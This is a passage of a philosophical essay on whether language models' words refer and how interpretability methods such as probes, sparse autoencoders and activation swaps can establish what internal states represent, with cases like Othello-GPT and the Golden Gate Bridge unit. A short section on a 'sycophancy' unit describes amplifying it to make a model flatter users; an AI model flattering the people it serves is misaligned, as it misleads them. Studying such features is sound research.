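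A researcher may be able to detect part of the problem from the activations. If the model uses the same state for "Atlas" in both old and new documents, it is treating two machines as one. She would need the company's records to find out which machines it has confused and when the name moved from one to the other.

Reference might also change without any retraining. Suppose the company stops updating the model but keeps using it after replacing the machine. The model's weights still carry what it learned about the old Atlas, but every new prompt is about the new one. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, states that got their functions from the old training would presumably keep those functions, so the model may be applying old information to the wrong machine. On Evans's account, it matters how much of the information the model is using comes from each machine. On either account, a label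 that was correct last year may be wrong today, even if the model's weights are the same.

Cappelen and Dever's hardest case is a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its own categories after training and eventually begins to disagree with the labels it learned from. It may have become better than its trainers at recognising cancer, found a medically better category that cuts across what doctors call cancer, or drifted into tracking an arbitrary mixture of blood chemicals. Follow-up studies of the patients could help doctors tell these possibilities apart. But Cappelen and Dever suspect that whether such a program has kept its original reference is often not yet settled, and will depend partly on how people decide to use and talk about these systems.

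## Whether a model's words have a meaning to compare

All these views assume that a model's output means something. In 2021 Emily Bender and her colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" that produce the appearance of language without communicating anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this charge relies on a theory of meaning based on reference and speakers' intentions. The charge has less force if a word's meaning consists in its relations to other words. But even philosophers who base meaning on reference disagree about whether a model's words refer to anything.

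### Luke's text message

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine that ants at a picnic leave a trail that happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same words. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved it.

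Luke had never heard of Peano until he read an article consisting of that one false sentence. His only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the word refers to Peano because of its *natural history*, the chain of uses from Peano through other speakers and the article to Luke.

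They use the case against the common argument that a model's words can't refer because the model receives only strings of symbols, and the arrangement of symbols doesn't determine what they stand for. They reply that the strings have natural histories too, and that a model needn't know those histories any more than Luke does. In their view, what matters is whether the model belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They think the model's ordinary-looking conversation is some evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have settled the question.

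They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, where his only contact with the world is a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to chat fluently and wrote that Peano proved incompleteness, we would take him to be talking about Peano. This supports the claim that isolation doesn't prevent reference. It doesn't show that a model is enough like Izzy, who presumably means what he writes, for its words to refer too.

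On this account, a word can refer to something even if the system that wrote it represents almost nothing about that thing. A sentence containing the word can then be meaningful even though much of its meaning has no counterpart inside the system. Suppose a model has learned only what Luke has about Peano. A researcher who labels one of the model's states "Peano" refers to the right man, but her readers will expect the state to carry information about him, and it only links his name to a proof he never gave.

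### Water or oxygen

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that natural history can't explain reference by itself. He argues that explanations answer questions of the form "why this rather than that?", so they have to identify a difference between the two cases. Suppose John has untreated syphilis and develops paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, while José and Maryan have neither disease. John's untreated syphilis explains why he developed paresis and they didn't, because it is a difference between him and them.

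The natural history of our word "water" distinguishes H₂O from XYZ, since only H₂O played a part in it. But that history also connects the word with oxygen, which was in every lake and glass of water, so it doesn't by itself explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than to oxygen.

Ostertag disputes the suggestion that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" only for pure samples of H₂O. Chemists also ask for a glass of drinking water, Ostertag replies, and their usage varies even in the laboratory. A chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept a liquid that would ruin an experiment sensitive to isotopes. Someone who says we defer only to the right uses among chemists must explain how we select them, and it is hard to see how to do this without mentioning anyone's beliefs or abilities.

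This problem applies equally to theories of human reference. Something must have settled that "water" names the liquid and not one of its ingredients, perhaps what early speakers were trying to talk about. Later speakers could then inherit that meaning. If a model can inherit it too, it wouldn't need to settle the question again.

Ostertag's other objection concerns speakers' intentions. Each new speaker in Kripke's naming chain must intend to use the name for the same person, so someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give that name to his pet aardvark starts a new chain. If models can't intend to keep a name's reference, the chain may stop at the training text. Ostertag accepts that a model's words would refer if models could have such intentions, or if reference didn't require deferring to other people's usage, but he doubts both. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this difficulty.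 They observe that children use names successfully without any explicit thoughts about reference, so the intention must require very little, and they leave open whether models can have it.

Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states and argues that the names they use refer anyway. In a reply to his critic Mitchell Green, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, he explains that people's intentions matter because people can choose whether to continue an existing use of a name. Developers build models to use words as the training texts use them, and Koch thinks this design keeps the reference constant without any intention. Green had proposed that sensitivity to grammar was enough for a model's words to carry their usual meaning and reference. Koch answers that if he made up the name "Buguhajorishka" and a stranger happened to have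 it, his good grammar wouldn't make him refer to that person. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's claim that models join human naming chains, but allows that their outputs can have meaning and be true or false.

Koch's proposal is attractive, but a model can fail to do what it was designed to do. If a user tells a model that Napoleon is her aardvark, the model should use the name for the aardvark in that conversation and for the emperor elsewhere. A model that confused the two and wrote that the aardvark had lost at Waterloo wouldn't be reliably continuing either use.

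### Words without an object at the other end

Names and words for natural kinds are the easiest cases for an externalist. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, ask what "democracy" or "love" would trace back to, since nobody could have introduced either word by pointing at an object. They also ask what location a model has for "here" to refer to, and whom "us" refers to in its output.

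Baggio and Murphy are internalists. They think words are instructions for the mind to assemble concepts, and that people use words to refer to things, but words alone refer to nothing. In their view, two people can talk to each other because they understand language in similar enough ways. They argue that even if the environment helps determine what a word refers to, the speaker's mental states determine *how* it refers, such as whether "water" covers everything that looks like water or only what has the same chemical composition. They believe that models lack the cognitive systems for this, and that therefore neither a model nor its words can refer.

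Baggio and Murphy still want to be able to call a model's statements false, so they suggest that a model's text can be *about* electrons, in the sense of having them as its subject matter, without referring to them. If "Peano taught in Bologna" meant nothing when a model wrote it, the sentence would be false only under the interpretations readers chose to give it, and readers might choose differently.

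Their suggestion would permit a limited form of direct mapping. A researcher could match a passage about electrons with an internal state for the topic of electrons. But "electrons have a negative charge" and "electrons have a positive charge" share a topic, so the match wouldn't show which of them the model represents. For the same reason, a sentence can't be false unless it says something definite about its subject.

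### The case for meaninglessness

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that model outputs have no literal meaning:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if certain communicative intentions lie behind it.
2. Language models can't have intentions of the right kind.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Their evidence that meaning requires intentions starts with sentences that have several readings, such as the one about the bat in the window. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", the glasses are most naturally Maya's. But if we know that Sita has poor eyesight and needs her red glasses to see that far, we can easily read them as Sita's. What the speaker intended determines which reading is correct. "Malik is quite tall" is likewise true of a 130 cm tall five-year-old if the speaker is comparing him with other boys his age, and false if she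 is comparing him with people in general.

They then extend the point to every sentence. Marks on paper have no meaning in themselves, and the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which variety she is using. But in Toronto she can't use the sentence to talk about a car unless she can expect her listeners to understand.

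The extension is less convincing than the examples. Something has to connect a string of marks to the conventions of English, but it needn't be an intention of whatever produced the string. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful even though the photocopier intends nothing, because the copy preserves what Carson intended. The intentions can therefore belong to an earlier writer, and the question becomes whether a model preserves them.

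The intentions that they require are modest. Sita has two concepts, one for the animal and one for the sports equipment. If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say "bat", that is enough for her to intend to talk about an animal, even if she has never thought about meaning or convention. They offer several reasons why models can't manage even this:

- The procedure that splits text into tokens aims at efficiency, so many tokens aren't meaningful units.
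- A model assigns "bat" the same vector whether the word stands for an animal or a piece of sports equipment.
- The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors tells it that they encode a language.
- Training rewards a model for predicting tokens, so at most it has beliefs about which tokens tend to occur together.
- A model picks its next token partly at random and can contradict itself from one occasion to the next, whereas Sita's possible wordings all express what she believes.

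The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector a model looks up when it first reads the token. Later activations for the word depend on its context, as in the earlier example of "play". The Dallas experiment is evidence against the idea that a model uses only the likelihood of token sequences, because an intermediate state for Texas affected the answer. The objection about randomness would not apply to a model that always picked the most likely token.

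Hattiangadi and Schoubye's stronger point is that any set of vectors admits many interpretations, but the same is true of any set of neurons. They need to explain what makes Sita's concept a concept of bats and why nothing in a model could meet the same condition. Their own account of implicit beliefs requires internal units that correspond to things and whose properties vary systematically with the properties of those things, and researchers can look for such units in a model.

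Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree with externalists that a speaker can refer to Peano while knowing nothing true about him, but, like Kripke, they require her to defer to earlier users of the name. They also criticise Cappelen and Dever's appeal to the dominant source of a system's information. If a famous boxer were the dominant source of a model's vector for "Muhammad", the model would refer to the boxer even when telling another Muhammad his credit score. This example, too, assumes that one vector serves for every use of the name. More basically, Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a vector doesn't represent something merely because that thing caused it, since most effects don't represent anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account avoids this objection because it requires more than causation.

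Conceptual role semantics seems to work best for logical words. On that theory, a system means conjunction by "and" if it moves from the sentences A and B to "A and B", and from "A and B" back to each of them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply to internalists that a circuit can have this structure without meaning anything. A lamp wired to two switches in series lights only when both are closed, but this pattern amounts to conjunction only if the things it combines can be true or false. They are right that such a small pattern leaves its interpretation open. An internalist would appeal to a much larger pattern, which connects "and" to "true", "because" and thousands of other words and therefore fits far fewer interpretations.

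Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that model outputs seem meaningful because readers give them an *ersatz* meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. If you ask a model whether any mammals can fly and it answers that a bat can, you take "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and true. The pretence is useful, and people can gain knowledge through it.

If this is correct, a researcher who labels an internal state with the model's own sentence is using a meaning she supplied herself. The state might still have content. For example, even if Othello-GPT's lists of moves mean nothing when it writes them, its activations could represent which squares are occupied. The researcher could describe that content in English, but her evidence would have to come from experiments on the state, because the output would have no meaning to compare with the state's content.

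### Inherited meaning

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines *bibliotechnism*, the idea that models transmit what people have written, as libraries and printing presses do, without having beliefs or intentions. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word has *basic* meaning. The same word on a photocopy of her page has *derivative* meaning, which it inherits from the original, even if the page blew into a broken photocopier and nobody meant to copy it.

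Models write new sentences, however, so they can't simply be copying. Lederman and Mahowald consider simpler programs to address this problem. One picks single words at random from human texts. When it prints "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, because the program copied it from a text about him. If it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because the words came together only by chance. Another program takes a human sentence and replaces the name, which might give "Plato was born in 1564". That sentence is new and false but still meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

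They argue that language models preserve a more general feature of text, which they call *intelligibility*. A text is intelligible if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of its language. Models trained on intelligible text almost always produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. A new sentence can therefore inherit from the training data both the meanings of its words and whatever binds them into a sentence.

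Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models respond only to statistical patterns. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings, and note that a model trained on its texts could end up with exactly the same weights. But the texts in this example have different meanings and are just as intelligible. Lederman and Mahowald could say that the second model inherits the other community's meanings, as a photocopier there would. Ambiguity is a harder problem for them. When a model trained on both senses of "bat" uses the word in a new sentence, they need to explain which of the earlier uses the new one continues.

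The clearest example of a meaningful word with no matching internal content comes from the program that picks words at random. The program has no information about Shakespeare, yet its word refers to him. If a language model's words get their meaning in the same way, its writing meaningfully about Shakespeare is no evidence that any of its activations represent him.

### Marion Starlight

A new name has no earlier uses from which it could inherit a reference. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them using that name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", a figure in the French Revolution who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, became increasingly paranoid and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though no text in the training data used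 it for him.

A bibliotechnist has to find human intentions somewhere else, and Lederman and Mahowald doubt that the obvious candidates work. They expect models without fine-tuning on human feedback to do the task nearly as well, in which case the fine-tuning can't be essential. Relying on the developers' intentions would give odd results if one team built a model as a chatbot and another built the same model only to measure the probability of sentences. The user's intentions can't be essential either, because a random process could produce the same prompt. They find the reader's intentions the most promising candidate. But if a species of frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain, the frog wouldn't be speaking English, even though a listener could learn about the weather from it.

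If models had intentions, there would be no puzzle, because ChatGPT could intend "Marion Starlight" to name Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald consider *interpretationism*, which applies the predictive test for belief described earlier to desires and intentions too. Interpretationists look for attributions that predict behaviour accurately, apply to many situations and are easy to use. For example, if a model claims without evidence that a professor called Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. Lederman and Mahowald take novel reference to be some evidence that models have attitudes, though they have some sympathy for the alternative that the invented names don't refer.

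Interpretationism gives direct mapping little support. On this view, a belief need not correspond to any particular internal state, so a researcher could fail to find such a state even when the attribution is correct.

### Where evidence about internal states would help

No experiment on activations could show whether natural history is enough for reference. Baggio and Murphy mention a model trained only on records of ant trails that accidentally spell out English sentences. If those records happened to match the text of Wikipedia exactly, this model and one trained on Wikipedia could have identical weights. Mandelkern and Linzen could still say that only the Wikipedia model's "Peano" refers to Peano. Such experiments also couldn't show whether Kripke was right to require an intention, or whether "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen.

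The claim that models have no implicit intentions is easier to test, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye say what such an intention would involve. Researchers could record a model's activations for "bat" in passages about caves and in passages about cricket. They could then insert each pattern while the model continues a story that begins "A bat is stuck in the window". If the cave pattern led the model to write about wings and the cricket pattern led it to write about a broken pane, the model would have a state that distinguishes the two senses and helps to cause what it writes. This result would also help defenders of the inheritance view identify which earlier uses of "bat" the new one continues.

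Such a result would refute the claim that models don't distinguish the two senses at all, but it wouldn't prove that the state represents animals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cautions that a mapping between internal states and the world doesn't establish representation, since models with similar internal geometry may be responding to different properties of their input.

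An experiment on "Marion Starlight" might show whom the name referred to, if anyone. Much of the description also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who served with Robespierre on the Committee of Public Safety and died with him. It would support the view that the name referred to Robespierre if a state otherwise associated with him was active before the model invented the name, and if replacing that state with the one for Saint-Just changed the later details. If the model had no such state and was only combining typical facts about revolutionaries, there would be less reason to think that the name referred to anyone.

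Lederman and Mahowald don't expect better interpretability to undermine the interpretationist's case, just as neuroscience hasn't stopped us from explaining people by their beliefs. Yet they deny that ELIZA, an early chatbot, has beliefs, because describing it as a lookup table better predicts its behaviour, including its mistakes. Evidence about a larger model's internal workings could likewise count against the claim that it has beliefs, if that evidence revealed a mechanism that was simple enough to use and predicted the model's answers about Lu better than the supposed belief does.

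## What fixes the content of an internal state

Suppose researchers find that a model has one activation pattern for "bat" in passages about caves and another in passages about cricket. The first pattern might represent bats, caves, small flying animals, or the fact that words like "wings" often come next. Philosophers have proposed several conditions that could determine which of these it represents, and interpretability methods can test some of them.

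### Information, use, history and structure

Smoke carries information about fire because fire is more likely where there is smoke. The philosopher Fred Dretske set a stricter standard. He held that a state carries the information that something is so only if the state makes it certain, given suitable background conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that other philosophers require only that the state make it more likely. Researchers look for information in activations by training probes, or by collecting the texts that most activate a pattern and seeing what they have in common.

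Information alone cannot determine what an internal state represents, because it is too common. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree does not use it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that a system can share a lot of information with something in its environment and still have no state that represents that thing.

Information alone also cannot explain how a state can misrepresent something. Suppose a state in someone's brain occurs when she sees a dog and also, on dark nights, when she sees a fox. If the state represented whatever tends to cause it, it would represent "dog or fox", and she could never mistake a fox for a dog. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that every theory of representation has to deal with it. The same problem underlies the earlier doubt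 about whether SmartCredit represents "high risk" or "high risk or being one of Pat's three customers".

We can rule out tree rings by requiring that the rest of the system use the information. Researchers test this with interventions.

The system's history may then explain why it uses that information. *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) gives an example of Dretske's kind, in which a creature has an internal state that reliably occurs when fruit hangs overhead. Reaching up when the state occurs gets the creature food, so learning strengthens the link between the state and the reaching. The state then represents fruit because the creature came to use it as a sign of fruit, and it misrepresents what is overhead if a plastic apple triggers it.

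Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of how training gives internal states their functions belongs to this family. Goldstein and Levinstein think ordinary training meets the historical condition too, because it keeps weights that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection keeps traits that help animals survive. Unlike genetic mutations, the changes that training makes to weights aren't random, but they see no reason why this should matter.

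Even a complete history may not settle what an internal state represents. Frogs and toads snap at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) presents Nicholas Shea's theory, on which a frog's task is to catch flies, or nutritious things, because catching them kept the habit going. Karen Neander held that the state in a toad's brain represents small, dark, moving things. Shea and Neander can agree on the whole evolutionary history and still disagree about what the state represents.

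The remaining condition is a match in structure, as when the distances between marks on a map correspond to the distances between towns. Williams's example is a group of cells in a rat's brain, each most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places strongly excite one another, so the connections between cells mirror the layout of the rat's surroundings. In a language model, researchers can check whether the distances between activation vectors match relations between the things the words stand for.

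### Why the right answer is not enough

In 2023, researchers at Microsoft argued, based on GPT-4's answers, that the model showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Grzankowski objects that very different processes can produce the same answers, so researchers have to look inside a model to find out which one it uses.

He compares the problem to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. When asked for seven times two, Hans tapped his hoof fourteen times. Investigators noticed that he did well only when the person asking knew the answer, because he was picking up people's unintentional cues. The crowd took the taps to mean fourteen, but Hans was keeping track of the people around him.

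Given a sentence that describes John and Mary going shopping and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, adds "Mary". A person might reason that John is doing the giving and that people rarely give things to themselves. Researchers who traced the model's computation in 2022 found a simpler procedure. The model finds the names in the sentence, discards any that occur twice, and outputs the remaining one. Someone who relied on the meaning of the completed sentence might label an internal state "the person who receives the milk", but "the name that occurs only once" would be more accurate.

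Grzankowski also imagines two mortgage models that reject every Hispanic American applicant. One represents the applicants' ethnicity and bases its decisions on it. The other responds to a strange, financially irrelevant property that happens to belong to exactly the same applicants. A probe for ethnicity would succeed on both models. Researchers could tell the models apart only by inventing applications that have one property without the other.

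### Harding's three tests

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns some of these ideas into tests. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if

1. the pattern carries information about the property,
2. the system uses that information to perform its task, and
3. the pattern could misrepresent the property.

She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, rather than as a strict definition.

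For the information test, let Z be a property such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and let h be the activations. The information they share is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the activations and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the sentences are singular, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's expected error, measured in bits, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. So if the probe's error is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about number.

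To test whether a model uses information about grammatical number, researchers need an intervention that makes probes less certain about number while leaving probes for other properties roughly as they were. If the model's output then gets worse, the model was using the information. Harding illustrates the second requirement with the language model BERT, which might fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" with "waves" rather than "wave". If researchers erased the information about number and BERT no longer preferred "waves", they might conclude that it had been using number, when in fact their edit had also scrambled the information about how the words fit together.

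In one common method, researchers train a linear probe to detect a property from a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. They remove the information the probe relies on, train another, and repeat until no linear probe can detect the property. Harding points out that a more complex probe may still recover the property afterwards, so the model might be able to as well. The procedure can also damage information about other properties. Researchers can therefore miss the model's use of information about the property, or wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

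Harding illustrates a test for misrepresentation with a hypothetical case in which BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb, so she changes the activation until probes classify the word as a noun, altering as little else as possible. If BERT becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the original state misrepresented the word.

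*Representation in large language models* (2025) tests whether something is a representation using conditions for information and use very similar to Harding's. It doesn't require that misrepresentation be possible because, it argues, representation and misrepresentation don't explain success or failure by themselves. But a researcher who wants to know *what* a state represents still needs to distinguish a mistake from a correct representation with broader content. For example, if the state for "waltzes" represented "verb, or noun that looks like a verb", it would have been correct.

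Sometimes no intervention can change one property without changing another. Harding accepts that in such cases there may be no fact about which of the two the model represents.

### A decoder that knows too much

A powerful enough probe can find information that the model never uses. Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, says he can't read German well enough to recognise a verb. By combining Goedecke's reactions to many different strings of letters, a mind-reader who knew German could still find a pattern in his brain that occurs whenever he sees a verb, but the knowledge of what makes a word a verb would belong to the mind-reader. Similarly, a very large model could probably find a pattern for beliefs about other people's beliefs inside a tiny model that can't answer questions about such beliefs.

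Activations preserve most of the information in the input, so a probe that can do enough computation of its own may easily learn to use that information to work out the property it is trained to detect.

Harding describes a check called a *control task*. Researchers scramble the labels at random so there is no pattern to learn, then train the same kind of probe on them. If the probe succeeds, it must be memorising, so its success with the real labels is weak evidence about the model. Researchers can also use only probes that read activations in ways the model's later layers plausibly could. For example, if the later layers can only compute weighted sums, the probe should be linear too. Even then, the probe shows only that the information is available. Goedecke wouldn't trust a pattern until someone had strengthened or weakened it and seen what happened to the model's behaviour.

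### Whose disc is on the square

Othello is a good test of these methods because the correct board follows exactly from the list of moves. A player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can flip many discs, and the list of moves doesn't include these changes.

Li and colleagues (2022) built Othello-GPT without giving it the rules or a board. They then trained probes on its activations to classify each square as black, white or empty. Their best nonlinear probes misclassified fewer than 2% of squares, while linear probes misclassified 21 to 24%. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the worry that a powerful probe might have recovered the list of moves from the activations, learned the rules and computed the board from them.

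In Li and colleagues' editing experiments, described earlier, the model's predictions followed the edited board, even for positions that no real game could reach. This is good evidence that the model uses the information the probes found.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that what the model tracks is better described as whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as its colour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, with discs labelled this way, linear probes could recover the board and simple linear edits could change it. Linear probes had done badly with colours because the pattern for the moving player's discs goes with black before one move and white before the next, so a probe for black would also have to account for whose turn it was.

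"Mine" and "black" give the same information to anyone who knows whose turn it is, but "mine" describes the state better, much as "I am hungry" describes what two hungry people have in common better than "Anna is hungry". Grzankowski compares this progress to research on whether a toad's brain represents flies, shadows or food, where increasingly specific experiments have ruled out some answers.

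Later studies have mostly supported the result. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes work that found a linear representation of the board even in single-layer models, and a clearer one in models with more layers. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) retested the original model on 58,992 positions, and the model predicted a legal move in 99.94% of them.

*How High Is 0.6?* also asks how much of a probe's success is trivial. Every move names the square where a disc goes, so a probe can identify the occupied squares without information about colour changes. The study therefore compares probes with a baseline that ignores these changes. Only success beyond that baseline is evidence that the model tracks them. The study concludes that the evidence for an internal board is strongest when the labels are relative to the player about to move.

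*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that Li and colleagues edited several layers at once. Editing a single layer also had some effect, but editing several worked better, which suggests that the layers build up a representation of the board gradually and use it as they go. There may therefore be several states to label for each square. Goldstein and Levinstein mention evidence from 2024 that the model chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles. The model could still have a state for each square, but this evidence counts against saying that it represents the rules of Othello as a player would state them.

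Grzankowski suggests that the state may represent an abstract Othello board rather than a physical one. This seems right for the computer-generated training games, which involved no physical discs.

### The bridge and the flatterer

Researchers don't specify which concepts a sparse autoencoder should find, so it is less likely than a powerful probe to introduce a concept that wasn't in the model. But someone still has to interpret what each unit represents.

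The Golden Gate Bridge unit in Claude 3 Sonnet activated on texts and pictures of the bridge, which is evidence that its activity carried information about the bridge. Researchers also found that amplifying the unit changed the model's output. Other bridges can activate the unit too, so its content might be broader than the Golden Gate Bridge, or the model might associate other famous bridges with that one.

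The "sycophancy" unit may not stand for a concept, as Chalmers's doubt about its label suggests. If amplifying it makes the model flatter people more, its content might be closer to the instruction "flatter the user" than to the idea of flattery, or the unit might have no content and simply cause a certain style of writing.

Researchers could test whether a unit labelled "sycophancy" represents sycophancy by giving the model a story in which a courtier flatters a king and asking whether the courtier is sincere. If the unit is active while the model reads the story, and suppressing it makes the model miss the flattery, then the model uses the unit to recognise sycophancy in others. If the unit is active only when the model itself is flattering someone, the label describes the model's behaviour, not what the unit represents.

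The meaning of a unit's label depends on the outside world, because whoever reads the texts that activate the unit names it in ordinary English. "Golden Gate Bridge" refers to a bridge in San Francisco because of how English speakers use that name. A labeller on Twin Earth, with an identical unit and identical texts, would choose the same words but mean the bridge on her own planet.

The label also depends on which texts the labeller reads. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons and directions in BERT. A direction could seem to stand for one simple concept in one dataset and a different simple concept in another. They concluded that researchers should test their labels on several datasets.

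This could happen with the bridge if the labeller had only guidebooks to San Francisco. A unit that responded to every suspension bridge would be most active on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, so she would have no reason to choose a broader label. She would discover the mistake if she tried a book about New York, because the unit would respond to the suspension bridges there too. She can't read everything, so she should look for texts on which her label and the likely alternatives predict different activity.

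### Texas or the word "Texas"

Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" group of components in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a "California" group from a different prompt, and the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This is evidence about how the model uses those components. Harding warns that a researcher who borrows a state in this way has to assume that it represents what she thinks it does, and that the two prompts don't differ in any other way that matters. Replacing one group of components instead of the whole activation makes these assumptions safer, but Lindsey and colleagues still chose the groups and their labels.

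The swap also left open whether the internal state represents Texas, or only the word "Texas" or "the state whose capital is Austin".

The team also found, as Goldstein and Levinstein report, that the same core features are active in this model for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and that separate components put the answer into the right language. If the "Texas" group is also active when the model reads about Texas in Chinese, it probably doesn't represent just the English word.

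Researchers could test the description "the state whose capital is Austin" by asking the model for the largest city in the state containing Dallas and making the same swap. If the answer changed from "Houston" to "Los Angeles", the internal state would be doing more than linking Dallas to a capital. Each further question about Texas whose answer changed in the right way would strengthen the case for the simple label.

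### When a match in structure counts

Text-only language models often have activations whose structure matches the world. Williams discusses a 2021 study in which similar colours, such as violet and blue, tended to have similar activation patterns. Williams also discusses work by Gurnee and Tegmark that found directions in activation space matching the dates of events and the locations of places.

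Williams argues that matches between relations inside a system and relations outside it are easy to find. The distances between activation patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the frog's brain doesn't represent asteroids. The frog would do no better or worse if the asteroids moved. Williams thinks a match supports a claim about content only if the system *exploits* it. The system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and its success at some task must depend on how well those relations match the ones outside.

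The best evidence he finds for sensitivity is from Merullo and colleagues (2024). When a model answered a question about the capital of Poland, one of its layers added a vector to the activation, which changed the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model was processing "China" produced "Beijing", and with "Somalia" it produced "Mogadishu". The model seemed to be using the same relation between vectors for many pairs of country and capital. However, the method had no effect in 37% of cases.

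Success is harder to test because the statistics of language also match the world. People use "turquoise" and "blue" in similar contexts partly because the colours are similar, so a model's activations could match the colours just because they match how people use colour words.

Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model's activations represent countries' real capitals or the cities most often mentioned with those countries. People probably mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Researchers could adjust the activations to fit either the real capitals or the most common pairings, and see which adjustment improves the model's performance more.

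What counts as better performance depends on how the developers trained the model. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anybody hears about it at first. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Williams argues that a model trained only to predict text has the prediction task, whereas fine-tuning on people's judgements about whether answers are helpful and honest can give a model the task of naming the capital. A model trained only on prediction might still represent the real capitals as a step towards predicting text, especially if it has to imitate both well-informed and badly informed writers.

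A study by Chen and colleagues (2023) comes close to the experiment Williams wants. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of two models, then pushed the activations towards or away from the correct coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the country a city was in, while pushing them closer helped a little. Williams thinks the researchers should have measured whether the answers became more or less probable rather than whether they were true, because both models had learned only to predict text. He also points out that they didn't compare this effect with the effect of changing how well the activations matched the statistics of language.

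Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident. They argue that language models meet the leading theories' conditions on information, causal role, structure and selection, and conclude that there is strong evidence these models represent the world. But their evidence comes from many models. Even if Othello-GPT uses information about its board and GPT-3 arranges colours correctly, this doesn't show that any one state in either model meets all the conditions for the same content.

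### What would stay the same on Twin Earth

If researchers repeated these experiments on two identical models, one trained on Earth and the other on Twin Earth, any result that had to be the same for both could support a claim about narrow content. If a result could differ, or if its description referred to something on only one of the planets, the researchers would be relying on facts about the model's surroundings.

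| Evidence | Must it be the same for both models? | What the researchers bring from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing one state with another changes the next word | Yes | Only the prompts |
| A probe reads whose disc is on a square | Yes | The rules of Othello |
| A probe reads the latitude of a city | No | An atlas |
| Correcting a state makes the answers more accurate | No | The facts the answers are about |
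| Training kept a state because it was useful | No | The model's history |
| The texts that activate a unit are about the Golden Gate Bridge | No | Where the texts came from |

The Othello probe belongs near the top because anyone who knows the rules can work out the board from the moves. But the correct answers for the latitude probe depend on where the cities are. If Twin Earth's map-makers had all copied the same mistake about a town, texts there could match ours exactly even though their town was in a different place from ours. The probe would then be correct on Earth but wrong on Twin Earth, like the earlier probe for H₂O.

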